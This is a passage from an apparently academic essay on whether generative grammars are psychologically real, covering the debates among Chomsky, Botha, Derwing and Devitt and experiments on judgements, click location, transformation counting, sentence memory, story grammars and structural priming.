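Chomsky considers whether the last step of the inference goes too far and thinks it doesn't. In his view, if someone demands proof that the bracketed clause is psychologically real, one can only repeat the evidence and the explanation or look for more evidence. He compares the linguist to an astronomer who studies the inside of the sun through light from its edge. The astronomer's theory is about the inside of the sun, even though the astronomer might well want better evidence for it.

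In the 1970s many researchers held that reaction times, recognition and recall bear on psychological reality, whereas intuitive judgements only support the linguist's constructions. In reply, Chomsky imagines that researchers find a pattern of electrical activity in the brain that accompanies all the clear cases of clauses with a question word at the front. They then find the same pattern when people hear "Violins are easy to play sonatas on", which has no audible question word. Chomsky agrees that this would be a new kind of evidence, and perhaps more persuasive than the old. But he rejects the idea that it would bear on psychological reality while the judgements did not, because he thinks data are not divided into those that confirm theories and those that establish reality.

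Chomsky kept to this view. In 1980 he described grammarians as stating "abstract conditions that unknown mechanisms must meet", and in 1986 he called the term "psychological reality" "hopelessly misleading and pointless". The philosopher Peter Slezak quotes both remarks to defend him in *Linguistic Explanation and 'Psychological Reality'*.

In 1992 Chomsky discussed experiments in which people heard a click during a recorded sentence and tended to place it nearer to a phrase boundary than it really was. In his response, which *Chomsky 1992 (part 2)* reproduces with a lecturer's comments, he argued that this revealed more about "the validity of the experiment than about phrase boundaries", because linguists already had much stronger evidence for phrase boundaries, and it belonged to a much richer theory. He objected to people calling that evidence "linguistic" rather than "psychological".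 If click experiments proved reliable enough, he thought linguists might use them where the other evidence was indecisive.

Scientists treat any new instrument in much the same way. Someone who invents a thermometer will try it on melting ice and, if it reads 20 degrees, blame the thermometer. Chomsky's attitude is sensible while a method is untried, but it would be a bad permanent policy, because if linguists blame the experiment whenever click results conflict with judgements, agreement between the two can't be strong evidence either.

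He is surely right about the labels. A judgement is something a person does, with causes in that person's head, so it is psychological evidence just as a button press is. But the best theory of the judgements may still be wrong about how the head produces them. The claim that a grammar is "about the mind" is compatible with all of Pylyshyn's grades, from a theory that only has to get the output right to one in which every symbol has a physical counterpart.

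### Botha's paradox

Botha thinks Chomsky's position defeats itself. We can read the explanation of the sonata question as a piece of formal grammar, with no claim about minds, and it already accounts for the judgement. Chomsky then adds that the clause and the movement exist in the speaker's mind. If this addition has any content, Botha argues, some possible evidence must bear on it without bearing on the formal grammar. Judgements can't be that evidence, because they support the grammar equally well with or without the addition. Chomsky therefore needs what Botha calls external evidence, meaning everything except judgements: slips of the tongue, language change, speech disorders and so on. (Brain recordings count as "external" too, although they come from inside the speaker.)

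But Chomsky's theory is about an ideal speaker, who knows the language perfectly and is free from memory limits, distraction and error. Botha takes this to mean that facts about all three are irrelevant in principle. On this reading, Chomsky's claim about the mind is empty without external evidence, but his idealisation excludes it. Botha calls this the Mentalist-Rationalist Paradox.

An idealisation limits what a theory describes without limiting the evidence that can test it. The law of falling bodies leaves out air resistance, but physicists can still test it by dropping real objects and allowing for the air. Chomsky accepts that the rules of grammar play a part in speaking and understanding, and he expects evidence about both to bear on the rules.

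Botha's demand for separate evidence is harder to dismiss. Chomsky could reply that no other science has to meet it. A chemist who claims that atoms exist, and not merely that substances combine as if they did, needs no separate evidence for the stronger claim. This is a fair point, but the history of chemistry partly supports Botha. For much of the nineteenth century, a chemist could treat atoms as just a convenient way to calculate proportions, and the last prominent sceptics gave way only after physicists had estimated the number of atoms in a sample by several unrelated methods. More measurements of proportions would probably not have persuaded them.

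Botha also complains that it is unclear what Chomsky is claiming exists in people's heads when he calls a rule, such as the movement of question phrases, psychologically real. When physicists say that the sun's heat comes from four protons fusing into an alpha particle, two positrons and two neutrinos, they know what all these things are, and they can produce fusion reactions on Earth. Botha suggests that Chomsky's claim might mean that people use the rule when they speak and understand, or that physical mechanisms in the brain realise it. Either interpretation would make the claim testable and make some kinds of external evidence more important than judgements. Chomsky's writings suggest he believes both things about grammars, but he won't make either a condition of psychological reality.

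This is Botha's best point, and it is close to Quine's demand for a criterion. Judgements may still be relevant to the mind, but we can't say how much they support a grammar's psychological reality until "psychologically real" has a specific meaning. In *Methodological Bases of a Progressive Mentalism* (1979), Botha proposes requiring external evidence and adding "bridge theories", which would connect that evidence to the grammar much as a linking hypothesis does.

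### Several ways to form a plural

Bruce Derwing, in *Problems in Establishing the Psychological Reality of Linguistic Constructs*, argues that any set of forms has many correct descriptions, and mentions the English plural as a simple case. The ending sounds like "s" in "cats", "z" in "dogs" and "iz" in "buses". A linguist could list three endings and state where each one belongs. Alternatively, there could be a single basic ending, "z", and two rules:

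- If the noun ends in a hissing sound, put a short vowel before the "z".
- If the "z" comes straight after a voiceless consonant, such as "t", change it to "s".

A third linguist might start from "iz" and delete the vowel in most words. All three analyses give the same plurals, so asking speakers whether "dogs" sounds right can't show which analysis matches the grammar in their heads.

In the version with two rules, the linguist also has to specify their order. If we apply the vowel rule first, "bus" plus "z" becomes "busiz", and the other rule no longer applies. If we apply the vowel rule second, the "z" has already turned into "s" after the voiceless "s" of "bus", and we get "busis". Derwing asks what sense this order makes psychologically if it has no relation to real time, and he knows of nobody who has even proposed a sensible answer. Until someone says what a piece of grammar corresponds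 to in the speaker, no one can tell which experiment would test it. He calls this the interpretation problem.

Derwing studied word pairs such as "fable" and "fabulous", which a linguist might derive from one stored form. He found that typical speakers recognise a common part in two words only if the words are similar enough in both sound and meaning, which these two are not. He concluded that, for all but a small minority of speakers, deriving both words from one stored form isn't psychologically feasible. He worried that knowing how to spell had influenced his subjects, and looked forward to a repeat of the work in Norway that would include Sámi speakers who couldn't read their own language.

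Asking people whether two words share a part is closer to the linguists' method than Derwing suggests. Both rely on people's judgements, and judging whether words share a part is more theoretical than judging how a sentence sounds. People might also store a form that two words share without being able to recognise it.

Chomsky can also reply that judgements about new words are more informative than judgements about familiar ones. The linguist Morris Halle pointed out that English speakers who pronounce "Bach" in the German way give it a plural in "s". English lacks the German word's final consonant, so speakers can't be consulting a list of English consonants that take "s". They seem to respond to a property that the German sound shares with "t" and "k". This rules out one version of the three-ending analysis but leaves open whether the basic ending is "z" or "iz". To decide, linguists might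 appeal to simplicity, which Derwing regards as an arbitrary criterion, or to what would work for other languages. Derwing is right that speakers' judgements of their own language can be compatible with several analyses, but so can experimental results, and Chomsky never claimed that judgements were the only evidence allowed.

### Devitt's bees

Botha and Derwing want better evidence for claims about the mind. Michael Devitt doubts that a grammar makes such claims at all. In a chapter of Barber's *Epistemology of Language* (2003), he considers a quick argument that he attributes to Chomsky:

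1. We have good evidence that the grammar is true.
2. A grammar is about psychological reality.
3. So we have good evidence that the rules of the grammar are psychologically real.

Devitt thinks this argument is "not only fast but dirty", because the second premise needs a defence. His favourite comparison is with bees. A bee that has found food returns to the hive and dances on the vertical face of the honeycomb. The angle between the waggling part of the dance and the vertical matches the angle, seen from the hive, between the food and the point on the horizon below the sun. When Devitt was writing, scientists had long known this but still couldn't explain how the bee does it.

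Devitt calls the rule about angles a structure rule, because it describes the dance the bee produces. The bee must also have processing rules, which govern how it produces the dance, and these may be nothing like the structure rule. They only have to respect it, meaning that the dance fits the structure rule when nothing goes wrong. Similarly, chess players make legal moves, but they don't have to think "this is a bishop, so it moves diagonally" every time.

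Devitt views sentences the same way. Spoken and written sentences are part of the physical world, and a grammar describes their structure, so linguists have a linguistic reality to study whatever turns out to be in the speaker's head. A true grammar implies only that "something-we-know-not-what" inside the speaker produces sentences of the right kind. This establishes that the speaker conforms to the grammar, but showing that the speaker embodies or explicitly represents it requires a further psychological assumption and evidence for that assumption.

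Devitt rejects the idea that intuitive judgements are "the voice of competence". On that view, the rules are represented in the speaker's mind, and the speaker derives judgements from them by something like unconscious deduction, which would make the judgements privileged information about the language. Devitt thinks intuitions are ordinary opinions that people form from experience, much as a gardener can see at a glance that a plant is sick. The system that understands speech has to provide the message, but he sees no reason for it to provide information about the syntax as well. He concludes that linguists should mostly trust their own intuitions, since they are the experts.

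Slezak objects that this gets perception wrong. Psychologists who study the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, want to know how it looks to people, and viewers can't be mistaken about that in any way that matters to the experiment. Slezak treats the two meanings of an ambiguous sentence as the same sort of data, so the two readings of the elephant sentence are a fact about how speakers hear it, and a linguist has no special expertise in how other people hear it.

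This is a good defence of judgements, but it justifies treating them only as effects of the grammar, not as reports about it. Someone who says that the cube has flipped gives a vision scientist an effect to explain, but has no special knowledge of how the visual system produced it.

Slezak also thinks much of the dispute is verbal. According to him, Chomsky never held that speakers consult a stored statement of the rules, and Devitt's requirement that processing respect the structure rules is the same as Chomsky's idea of conditions on unknown mechanisms. Slezak accepts that a system represents a rule if the rule is part of a correct abstract description of it, much as a program can describe a computer whatever its hardware. But this makes Chomsky's claim easier to defend only by weakening it. Two program-level descriptions of Buller's arithmetical machine gave the right outputs, but only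 one was true. If a grammar only states conditions that the mechanism must meet, it leaves open whether the mechanism has a part for each rule.

The philosopher John Collins attacks Devitt's linguistic reality more directly. He argues that linguists' explanations depend on the states of speakers and never on anything outside them. In the sonata example, Chomsky's explanation needs a silent subject, a silent "which" and an empty position after "on", none of which leaves any trace in the sound or on the page. These elements can explain why people dislike the question only if people somehow supply them.

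Devitt can say that a sentence has these properties because of its relations to other things, just as a piece of wood can be a pawn. Collins doubts that anyone could specify relations that would give these properties to elements nobody pronounces. The bee example doesn't support Devitt here, because a biologist can measure the angle of a dance without relying on a bee's judgement, but nobody can find the subject of "play" that way in a recording of someone saying "Violins are easy to play sonatas on". Collins therefore has the stronger argument about what this kind of grammar describes. He has not shown that the description is true, which still depends on whether some other theory could explain the same judgements.

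Jerrold Katz took a third view, that sentences are abstract objects, like numbers, and that linguistics is more like mathematics than psychology. He had earlier defended the psychological reality of grammars in a paper with Chomsky. Stainton (2014), in *Philosophy of Linguistics*, explains the motive by pointing out that studying logarithms is different from studying how people learn to calculate them. For a Platonist like Katz, judgements are intuitions about the abstract objects. What is in the speaker's head is a question for psychologists rather than linguists, and Platonism doesn't make it any easier to answer.

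### How reliable the judgements are

For decades linguists often relied on their own judgements and those of a few colleagues. Critics suspected that proper experiments would not confirm many of these judgements, especially because the people making them often knew which answer would support their theory. In *Assessing the reliability of textbook data in syntax*, Sprouse and Almeida (2012) tested 469 examples from David Adger's popular textbook *Core Syntax* on 440 people with no training in linguistics. The results matched at least 98 per cent of the textbook's judgements.

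Judgements about textbook examples are presumably among the most reliable in the field, so Sprouse and colleagues took a random sample from *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal, for 2001 to 2010. They selected 150 sentence types that linguists had marked as bad or doubtful and matched each with a similar but better one. They wrote eight versions of every type and tested them on 936 untrained participants in three experiments. In one, participants rated sentences on a seven-point scale. In another, they chose the better of two sentences. In the third, they gave each sentence a number in proportion to how good it sounded compared with a reference sentence, a method called magnitude estimation.

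The rate of agreement with the published judgements ranged from 85 to 99 per cent across five ways of analysing each experiment. The researchers' best estimate was 95 per cent, with a margin of error of a little over five percentage points. Mahowald and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2016 with 100 more pairs from the same articles. FORRT's catalogue lists their study as a successful replication of *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*. But they also found that the contrasts ranged from very large to small or nonexistent, so a linguist with a small contrast would do well to run an experiment.

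These results make it less urgent to decide whose intuitions to trust. If untrained people and professional linguists agree about 95 per cent of the time, most published contrasts can't be products of the linguists' theories.

The 95 per cent does not cover all the data linguists use, though. Sprouse and colleagues estimate that only 48 per cent of the English examples in those articles were plain judgements of acceptability, the only kind they tested. Another 23 per cent concerned what a sentence can mean, and 15 per cent concerned which noun a pronoun can refer to. For example, "he" can't refer to Fred in "He thinks Fred is clever", but "his" can in "His mother thinks Fred is clever". Contrasts like this are important evidence for trees, because the pronoun comes before the name in both sentences. Judgements about meaning and pronouns may be just as reliable as judgements of acceptability,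 but these experiments don't show that they are.

### What a stable judgement leaves open

A judgement can be perfectly stable without revealing its cause. Consider this well-known example:

The apartment that the maid who the service had sent over was well decorated.

Many people read "The apartment that the maid who the service had sent over was well decorated" without noticing a problem. But the sentence has three subjects and only two verb phrases. "Had sent over" goes with the service and "was well decorated" with the apartment, which leaves none for the maid. In 1999, Edward Gibson and James Thomas found that readers rated sentences with a verb phrase missing in this way about as highly as the complete versions. The usual explanation is that readers forget they are still waiting for a verb.

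Linguists rely on easier cases to conclude that the sentence is ungrammatical even though speakers accept it. Speakers reject "The apartment that the maid was well decorated", and a grammar that allowed the longer sentence but not this shorter one would need a very peculiar rule. Readers who reread the longer sentence can also see that something is missing. This argument is reasonable, but it means that linguists use their theory to decide which judgements reflect the grammar. They therefore need independent evidence about memory, because otherwise they could blame memory for any judgement that conflicts with the theory.

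Testing more participants would only confirm that people accept the apartment sentence and reject the one about the boat. A linguist who assumed that people accept all and only grammatical sentences would still get the grammar wrong in both cases. The same caution applies to judgements collected from a language model.

It also applies to the sonata question. Some researchers, including the psycholinguist Robert Kluender, have argued that moving a phrase out of an island sounds bad because it overloads the listener's memory, rather than because a rule forbids it. If so, the judgement in the first step of Chomsky's inference is sound, but the explanation in the second may be wrong. Jon Sprouse, Matt Wagers and Colin Phillips tested this in 2012 by checking whether people with worse memories judge such sentences more harshly, and found no such relationship. Their result counts against the simplest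 version of the memory theory, and to get it they had to measure memory as well as acceptability.

Even when the grammar causes a judgement, several grammars may predict the same one. The two grammars for the elephant sentence allow the same strings but differ over whether "elephant in my pajamas" is a constituent. We can get more evidence by extending the language and asking about meaning. In "I shot this elephant in my pajamas and you shot that one", the word "one" can stand for "elephant in my pajamas". If "one" always replaces a constituent, this reading favours the grammar that treats the phrase as a constituent. But a defender of the other grammar could say that "one" refers to whatever kind of thing the speaker has just described, whether or not the words for it form a constituent. Speakers can tell us what the sentence means to them, but not which account of "one" is correct.

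## What recall, recognition and reaction times show

In the 1960s psychologists began to look for signs of grammatical structure that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of a sentence. They had people memorise sentences, recognise them later, transform them quickly or listen for noises in them. These experiments avoid some of the problems with judgements, but their evidence is still behavioural. To infer mental structure from errors or reaction times, researchers need a linking hypothesis, and these hypotheses have often proved less reliable than the experimental results.

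### Errors between phrases

Neal Johnson (1965) had people learn sentences such as "The tall boy saved the dying woman" and recite each one when he gave them its number. For each word, he worked out how often people got it wrong when they had just got the previous word right. People who remembered "tall" usually remembered "boy" as well, but they were much more likely to make a mistake going from "boy" to "saved", where the subject ends. In "The house across the street is burning", errors peaked after "house" and after "street".

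Johnson's linking hypothesis was that people store a phrase as one unit and retrieve it whole, so most errors should fall between phrases. But errors could also fall there because the words inside a phrase are easier to guess. A noun is almost certain to follow "the tall", whereas thousands of verbs could follow "the tall boy". The main break in the sentence also separates a person from what that person did, so people who remembered only the meaning, piece by piece, might make errors in the same places.

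In *Phrases vs meaning in the immediate recall of sentences*, Townsend and Saltz tested Johnson's measure on 25 people, who heard three sentences at a time and recalled them at once. Errors were not always more likely at the phrase boundary than elsewhere. People recalled the subject, verb and object best, whatever the type of sentence, and Townsend and Saltz concluded that meaning was a better candidate than the phrase for the unit of recall. This doesn't refute Johnson's findings, because immediate recall is a different task from learning a list, but it makes it hard to infer constituents directly from a pattern of errors.

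### Where people hear a click

Jerry Fodor and Thomas Bever tested perception instead of memory in *The psychological reality of linguistic segments* (1965). This was the first of the click experiments that Chomsky later said showed more about the method than about phrases. Fodor and Bever assumed that a perceptual unit resists interruption, so people who hear a click in the middle of a unit will tend to place the click at its edge. *The Development of Psychological Models for Speech Recognition* (Fodor, Bever and Garrett, 1968) defines the strength of a break as the number of constituents that begin or end there. In "The men who whistled were happy", the strongest break is between "whistled" and "were", where five constituents begin or end.

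Fodor and Bever made nine copies of each of 30 sentences. One copy had a click at the main break, and the other eight had a click at one of four distances before or after it. Thirty-six people heard the sentence in one ear and the click in the other, then wrote down the sentence and marked where the click had come. They misplaced 80 per cent of the clicks, and 66 per cent of these errors were towards the main break. A habit of placing clicks too early could not have produced this result, because as many clicks came before the break as after it.

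Speakers often mark a major break with a pause or a change of pitch, which might attract the click without any help from grammar. To rule this out, Garrett, Bever and Fodor (1966) spliced their tapes so that the same recording followed two different openings:

- "In order to catch his train George drove furiously to the station."
- "The reporters assigned to George drove furiously to the station."

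The main break comes before "George" in the first sentence and after it in the second. For the first sentence, listeners placed the click just before "George" in nine responses and just after it in none. For the second, they placed it just before in one response and just after in eleven. Four of the six pairs of sentences showed a clear difference of this kind, and the other two showed a less clear one in the same direction.

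The response-bias objection is harder to answer. People who didn't notice where the click came have to guess, and the gap between two clauses is a natural place to mark it. *Click monitoring revisited* (Cohen and Mehler, 1996) describes an experiment in which Arthur Reber (1973) encouraged people to mark a click even when there wasn't one. They tended to mark these at syntactic boundaries too. The tendency to place clicks at boundaries may therefore come from how people answer rather than how they hear.

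Bever, Hurtig and Handel (1975), in *Response Biases Do Not Account for the Effect of Clause Structure*, replied with an experiment that included some sentences without a tone. The pattern of guesses for those sentences did not explain why people located tones between clauses so accurately, or why they reported hearing so many other tones there. Holmes and Forster, in *Click location and syntactic structure*, also found that people located clicks most accurately at major clause boundaries, and that this accuracy was independent of the tendency to shift other clicks towards those boundaries. So response bias probably explains part of the effect, but not all of it.

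People might also hear the click correctly and misremember its position afterwards. Fodor and colleagues pointed out that people find random strings of words harder to remember than sentences but make smaller errors when locating clicks in them. In another experiment, people heard each sentence twice and didn't have to write it down. They said whether the click came in the same place both times, and then whether the two sentences were identical. In ten of the eleven comparisons that showed any difference, they judged the clicks to be in the same place more often when a major break lay between the two positions. But V. M. Holmes and Kenneth Forster objected that people now had to remember two clicks and compare two sentences, and doubted that any version of the location task could separate perception from memory.

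Holmes and Forster therefore asked people simply to press a key when they heard the click, testing 40 people in each of the two experiments in *Detection of extraneous signals during sentence recognition*. In the first half of a sentence, people reacted about 30 to 36 milliseconds faster to a click at a major break than to one not at a break. The difference was much smaller or absent in the second half, and minor breaks made no reliable difference overall. The new linking hypothesis is that people have less attention to spare for clicks while they are processing a clause. The difference is too small to explain why people misplace clicks by whole words, since 36 milliseconds is only about a third of the length of a syllable, but it suggests that something happens at clause boundaries while people are listening.

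Cohen and Mehler used the same method on French sentences about a scientist and a doctor. The clause "qui connaît le docteur" means that the scientist knows the doctor, while "que connaît le docteur" means that the doctor knows the scientist. The two clauses differ by a single sound. When the click came just after the clause, people took longer to respond in the "que" version, by 16 milliseconds in one experiment and 24 in another. When it came just before the end of the clause, the version made no difference. The listeners were evidently working out who knew whom, which requires some sensitivity to structure but not necessarily a full syntactic tree.

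Other results suggest that clicks pick up something less specific than syntax. Fukuda, in *Click Monitoring and the Perceptual Segmentation of Speech Sequences*, allowed for response bias and found that clicks moved towards boundaries even in meaningless sequences of letters. In *Listeners’ responses to extraneous signals coincident with English and French speech*, English and French speakers responded to clicks in both languages with the same pattern, which suggests that higher-level processing of language played no part. (That experiment compared kinds of words, such as nouns and articles, and not clause boundaries.)

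Tabachnick, Marušič and Žaucer (2026), in *Slovenian clitics prefer to cliticize to the right*, revived the method after about half a century, using beeps and 49 listeners. They tested whether certain short unstressed words in Slovenian attach to the word before or the word after, and the results suggested the word after. But they assume that listeners hear beeps as shifted to the edges of prosodic units, the groups into which a listener divides speech by rhythm and melody. These units often coincide with constituents, but not always. The assumption would also account for the "George" sentences, because listeners could impose a different rhythm on the same recording depending on the opening they had heard. The same displaced click can therefore be evidence for syntax or for prosody, depending on the linking hypothesis.

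### Counting transformations

A sentence's tree is distinct from the rules that build it. In Chomsky's 1957 grammar, some rules build a basic tree, and others, called transformations, change it into a different one. "Jane liked the old woman" needs no optional transformation. "The old woman was liked by Jane" needs the passive transformation, and "The old woman wasn't liked by Jane" needs the negative one as well. The derivational theory of complexity is the hypothesis that the more rules a grammar uses to derive a sentence, the harder the sentence is for people to process.

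At first the theory did well. Harris Savin and Ellen Perchonock (1965) read people a sentence followed by eight unrelated words, and asked them to repeat the sentence and then as many of the words as they could. They reasoned that a sentence with a longer derivation would take up more room in memory and leave less for the words. People recalled an average of 5.27 words after a simple active statement, 4.55 after a passive, 4.44 after a negative and 3.48 after a negative passive. They recalled more words after every type of sentence with one transformation than after any type with two, and sentence length did not explain the differences.

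Fodor and colleagues were struck that each transformation seemed to take up the same space in memory whatever else was in the sentence, though the figures they give vary somewhat. Making a sentence passive reduced recall by 0.72 of a word for a plain statement, 0.65 for a question, 0.56 for an emphatic sentence and 0.96 for a negative one. The pattern is still impressive, but it has other possible explanations. Sam Glucksberg and Joseph Danks argued in 1969 that people forgot more words because they took longer to get through the sentence first. Negatives and questions also differ from plain statements in meaning, so the extra load could come from the content people had to remember rather than from how the grammar derives the sentence.

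George Miller and Kathryn McKean (1964) measured time directly. Participants saw a sentence flash up, transformed it mentally in a specified way and then pressed a button, which stopped the clock and displayed a list where they had to find the result. Turning an active sentence into a negative took 1.13 seconds longer than the baseline, and turning it into a passive took 1.43 seconds longer. Doing both took 2.74 seconds longer, close to 2.56, the sum of the two separate increases.

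The trouble begins with the changes that don't start from an active sentence. Miller and McKean counted one step for turning a negative into a negative passive (add the passive) and two for turning a negative into a plain passive (remove the negative, add the passive). But a transformation in the 1957 grammar applies only to an underlying tree. Someone who really used that grammar would first have to undo every optional transformation in the sentence and then build the new sentence from scratch:

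| Change | Extra seconds | Steps as Miller and McKean counted them | Steps if people go back to the underlying tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| active to negative | 1.13 | 1 | 1 |
| active to passive | 1.43 | 1 | 1 |
| passive to negative passive | 1.66 | 1 | 3 |
| negative to negative passive | 1.87 | 1 | 3 |
| active to negative passive | 2.74 | 2 | 2 |
| negative to passive | 3.50 | 2 | 2 |

People made the two changes that need three steps under the grammar's own rules faster than the two that need only two steps. The times closely match Miller and McKean's count, but their count describes a sensible way of editing sentences, not the grammar. Fodor and colleagues made this objection even though the results had seemed to favour the theory.

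Other sentences did not fit this pattern. Miller and McKean themselves found that longer verb forms, such as "had been warning", were not reliably slower than "warned". In Jacques Mehler's recall study, people mistakenly simplified such verbs 155 times and complicated them 157 times. Fodor, Jenkins and Saporta (1965) found that people took longer to recognise "John swims faster than Bob swims" than "John swims faster than Bob", although the shorter sentence needs an extra transformation to delete the second verb. "John phoned the girl up" was no harder than "John phoned up the girl", although its derivation has the extra step of moving "up".

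Dan Slobin (1966) found that even passives did not always slow people down. Fortis (2023), in *Generative complexity and psycholinguistics*, reports that people responded to "the flowers are being watered by the girl" as quickly as to its active counterpart. They were slower with passives only when the roles could be swapped, as in "the boy was hit by the girl". Decades later, Cohen and Mehler's click experiments similarly found that people were slowed by sentences with reversible roles, but not by passives as such.

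The most direct test used sentences that are nearly impossible to understand:

The shot the soldier the mosquito bit fired missed.

Fodor and colleagues had MIT students paraphrase sentences such as "The shot the soldier the mosquito bit fired missed", which means that the mosquito bit the soldier, who fired the shot, which missed. They divided the number of subject and object relations each student got right by the seconds the student took to begin. The average score was about 0.37. It rose to about 0.66 when the sentences kept their relative pronouns, as in "The shot which the soldier that the mosquito bit fired missed". This agrees with the derivational theory, because leaving out the pronouns takes two extra transformations. But the pronouns might help simply because they show the listener which noun is the object.

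To separate the two explanations, the researchers added adjectives: "The first shot the tired soldier the mosquito bit fired missed". The grammar of the time derived "the tired soldier" from "the soldier is tired" in three transformations, by way of "the soldier who is tired". Two adjectives therefore add six transformations, three times as many as leaving out the pronouns does, so according to the theory performance should have dropped sharply. Instead, the average rose slightly, to about 0.48, when people heard the sentences, and hardly changed when they read them. Neither change was statistically significant.

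### Three places to put the blame

The theory's prediction has more than one premise, and a failed prediction doesn't tell us which of them is false:

1. The grammar correctly derives one kind of sentence with more transformations than another.
2. People who hear a sentence perform a mental operation for each transformation in its derivation.
3. Each extra operation takes extra time or memory.
4. So, other things being equal, sentences with more transformations should be harder.

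Fodor, Bever and Garrett rejected the second premise, which belongs to the processing model. In 1968 they had already distinguished the structures a grammar assigns from the operations it uses to derive them. They thought the evidence that the structures were psychologically real was abundant, but the evidence for the operations was equivocal. In their 1974 textbook, *The Psychology of Language*, they proposed that listeners recover the structure with heuristics, which are quick strategies that usually work. One is to assume that a noun, a verb and another noun stand for someone who acts, the action and its object. This explains Slobin's result. Listeners may at first take the boy as the hitter in "The boy was hit by the girl", but they don't take the flowers as the one acting in the sentence about the gardener.

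They also had some positive evidence that people use information about particular verbs. In one experiment, people had to arrange scrambled words into a sentence like "The letter which the secretary mailed was late". Another version used the verb "expected", which can also introduce a clause ("expected that it would rain"). People made more errors with the more flexible verb in 17 of the 30 sentences and fewer in only five. The two versions have the same derivation, so counting transformations would not predict the difference.

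Joan Bresnan (1978), in *A Realistic Transformational Grammar*, blamed the first premise. She wanted a grammar whose rules correspond closely to the operations people perform, so if the passive transformation corresponded to nothing listeners do, she saw that as a reason to remove it. In her account, a verb's dictionary entry also covers its passive form and states which phrase plays which role. A listener who hears "was watered" can look up the roles without reconstructing an active sentence. She kept transformations for constructions such as questions, in which a phrase can move over a long distance.

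Robert Berwick and Amy Weinberg challenged the third premise, the linking hypothesis, in the 1980s. They argued that a listener might carry out several operations at once, so a derivation with more steps need not take longer. On this view, the experiments are not evidence against the transformational grammar or its close relation to processing.

Bresnan's choice seems to me no more forced by the data than the others, but it has a practical advantage.

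If listeners use the rules of grammar, experiments on processing can count for or against those rules. Fodor, Bever and Garrett hold that listeners never use transformations, and if they are right, no result about processing can support one. Their view may well be true, but it implies that the mind represents syntactic trees while the rules stay in Pylyshyn's lowest grade, where only the output counts. Berwick and Weinberg's reply that some operations run at the same time is also legitimate, but anyone who uses it has to specify which ones, or it will fit any response time.

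The grammar also kept changing while psychologists were testing it. Fortis points out that Miller and McKean had miscounted the transformations under the 1957 rules, since "Jane didn't like the old woman" needs an extra rule to supply "did". In Chomsky's 1965 version, a sentence has a deep structure, which shows its basic grammatical relations, and a surface structure, the tree for the words as spoken. The rule for "did" now applied after deep structure, so researchers could defend the old results as measurements of deep structures instead of transformations. Fortis quotes the psychologist Judith Greene's warning that linguists might accept the data that suited them and attribute the rest to performance.

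### What remains after half a minute

If people do build trees, they don't seem to keep them for long. Jacqueline Sachs (1967) played people short passages and then tested them on one sentence, either immediately or after another 80 or 160 syllables. One passage, about the invention of the telescope, contained "He sent a letter about it to Galileo, the great Italian scientist". The test sentence was either identical, reworded ("He sent Galileo, the great Italian scientist, a letter about it"), made passive, or changed so that Galileo sent the letter. People tested immediately noticed all three changes. After 80 syllables, or about half a minute, they still usually noticed that Galileo had become the sender, but they did little better than chance on the two changes of wording.

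Sachs's linking hypothesis was that people who can't tell two sentences apart have lost whatever information distinguishes them. This is plausible, but it supports a conclusion only about storage. The immediate test shows that people had registered the wording, and they could have used a syntactic tree to work out the meaning and then discarded the tree. The experiment also doesn't show that they kept meaning rather than syntax. Making Galileo the sender changes the deep structure as well as the meaning, while the passive preserves the basic relations, so a person who stored only deep structures would have given much the same answers.

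John Bransford and Jeffery Franks (1971) used sentences that each combined four simple ideas, such as "The ants in the kitchen ate the sweet jelly which was on the table". People heard sentences containing one, two or three of the ideas ("The jelly was sweet", "The ants in the kitchen ate the jelly"), mixed with sentences from other sets, but never one containing all four. They then judged whether they had heard various sentences before and rated their confidence. The more ideas a sentence contained, the more confident they were that they had heard it, and they were most confident about the full sentences, which they had never heard. They firmly rejected sentences that mixed ideas from different sets. These results are hard to explain if people rely on stored sentences of any kind.

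Bransford and Franks concluded that people had merged the separate sentences into one representation of the whole scene, and that confidence measured how completely a test sentence matched it. But people would also be most confident about the full sentence if they kept traces of the separate sentences and their confidence rose with the number of familiar parts in a test sentence, since the full sentence has the most. Judith Reitman and Gordon Bower (1973) got a similar pattern with meaningless strings of characters, which can't describe a scene. People may still merge ideas, but this result shows that confidence in a sentence nobody heard is weak evidence that they do.

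Recognition tests can detect memory for a sentence's structure. Cleary and Langley (2007), in *Retention of the Structure Underlying Sentences*, used grammatical nonsense such as "Beautiful transportation sheds temporary plants". People gave higher recognition ratings to new strings that shared the structure of a string they had studied than to new strings with an unfamiliar structure. The effect disappeared when the word order was ungrammatical, as in "Sour a kick clean balloon hard". People who can't recall the exact wording of Sachs's sentence may therefore still retain some of its structure.

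### Grammars for stories

In the 1970s several psychologists extended grammars from sentences to whole stories. Perry Thorndyke's version (1977) begins with a rule that a story consists of a setting, a theme, a plot and a resolution. A plot consists of episodes, and an episode consists of a subgoal, one or more attempts to reach it and an outcome. Like the rules for the elephant sentence, these rules produce a tree, but its smallest pieces are statements instead of words.

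People were more likely to remember statements near the top of the tree than details near the bottom. They also remembered less when Thorndyke weakened the plot, for example by leaving out the goal. Jean Mandler (1978) mixed the events of two episodes together and found that people tended to separate them again when they retold the story. The linking hypothesis was that people have a mental scheme for stories and use it to store and retrieve what they read.

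John Black and Robert Wilensky (1979), in *An Evaluation of Story Grammars*, argued that knowledge of goals and events could do all this without a grammar. Suppose a farmer in a story walks to the capital. To classify this as an attempt, a reader has to know that the farmer wants something, that someone in the capital can provide it and that walking will get the farmer there. A reader who knows all that has already understood the episode, so applying the grammar adds nothing to their understanding. Black and Wilensky also argued that the grammars allowed texts that aren't stories and excluded some that are.

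Their alternative fits the recall data well. Statements near the top of Thorndyke's tree are mostly the ones the rest of the plot depends on, and anyone who keeps track of what each character wants will separate two mixed-up episodes. David Rumelhart, and Mandler with Nancy Johnson, defended story grammars the following year, but recall alone could hardly settle the dispute. Because the grammar defines its categories in terms of goals and attempts, changing a story's structure nearly always changes what happens in it. Structure is easier to separate from meaning in sentences, since "Beautiful transportation sheds temporary plants" has a subject and an object even though it makes no sense.

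### Structural priming

People tend to reuse a construction they have recently heard or said, even with different words, which psychologists call structural priming. Kathryn Bock (1986) had people repeat a sentence and then describe an unrelated picture, under the pretext of a memory test. They were more likely to say that a man was reading a book to a boy after repeating "The rock star sold some cocaine to an agent", and that he was reading the boy a book after "The rock star sold an agent some cocaine". Kyle Mahowald and colleagues combined the results of 73 articles in 2016 and estimated that people who would otherwise use a construction half the time use it 63 per cent of the time after a sentence that uses it, and 77 per cent if the two sentences also share a word.

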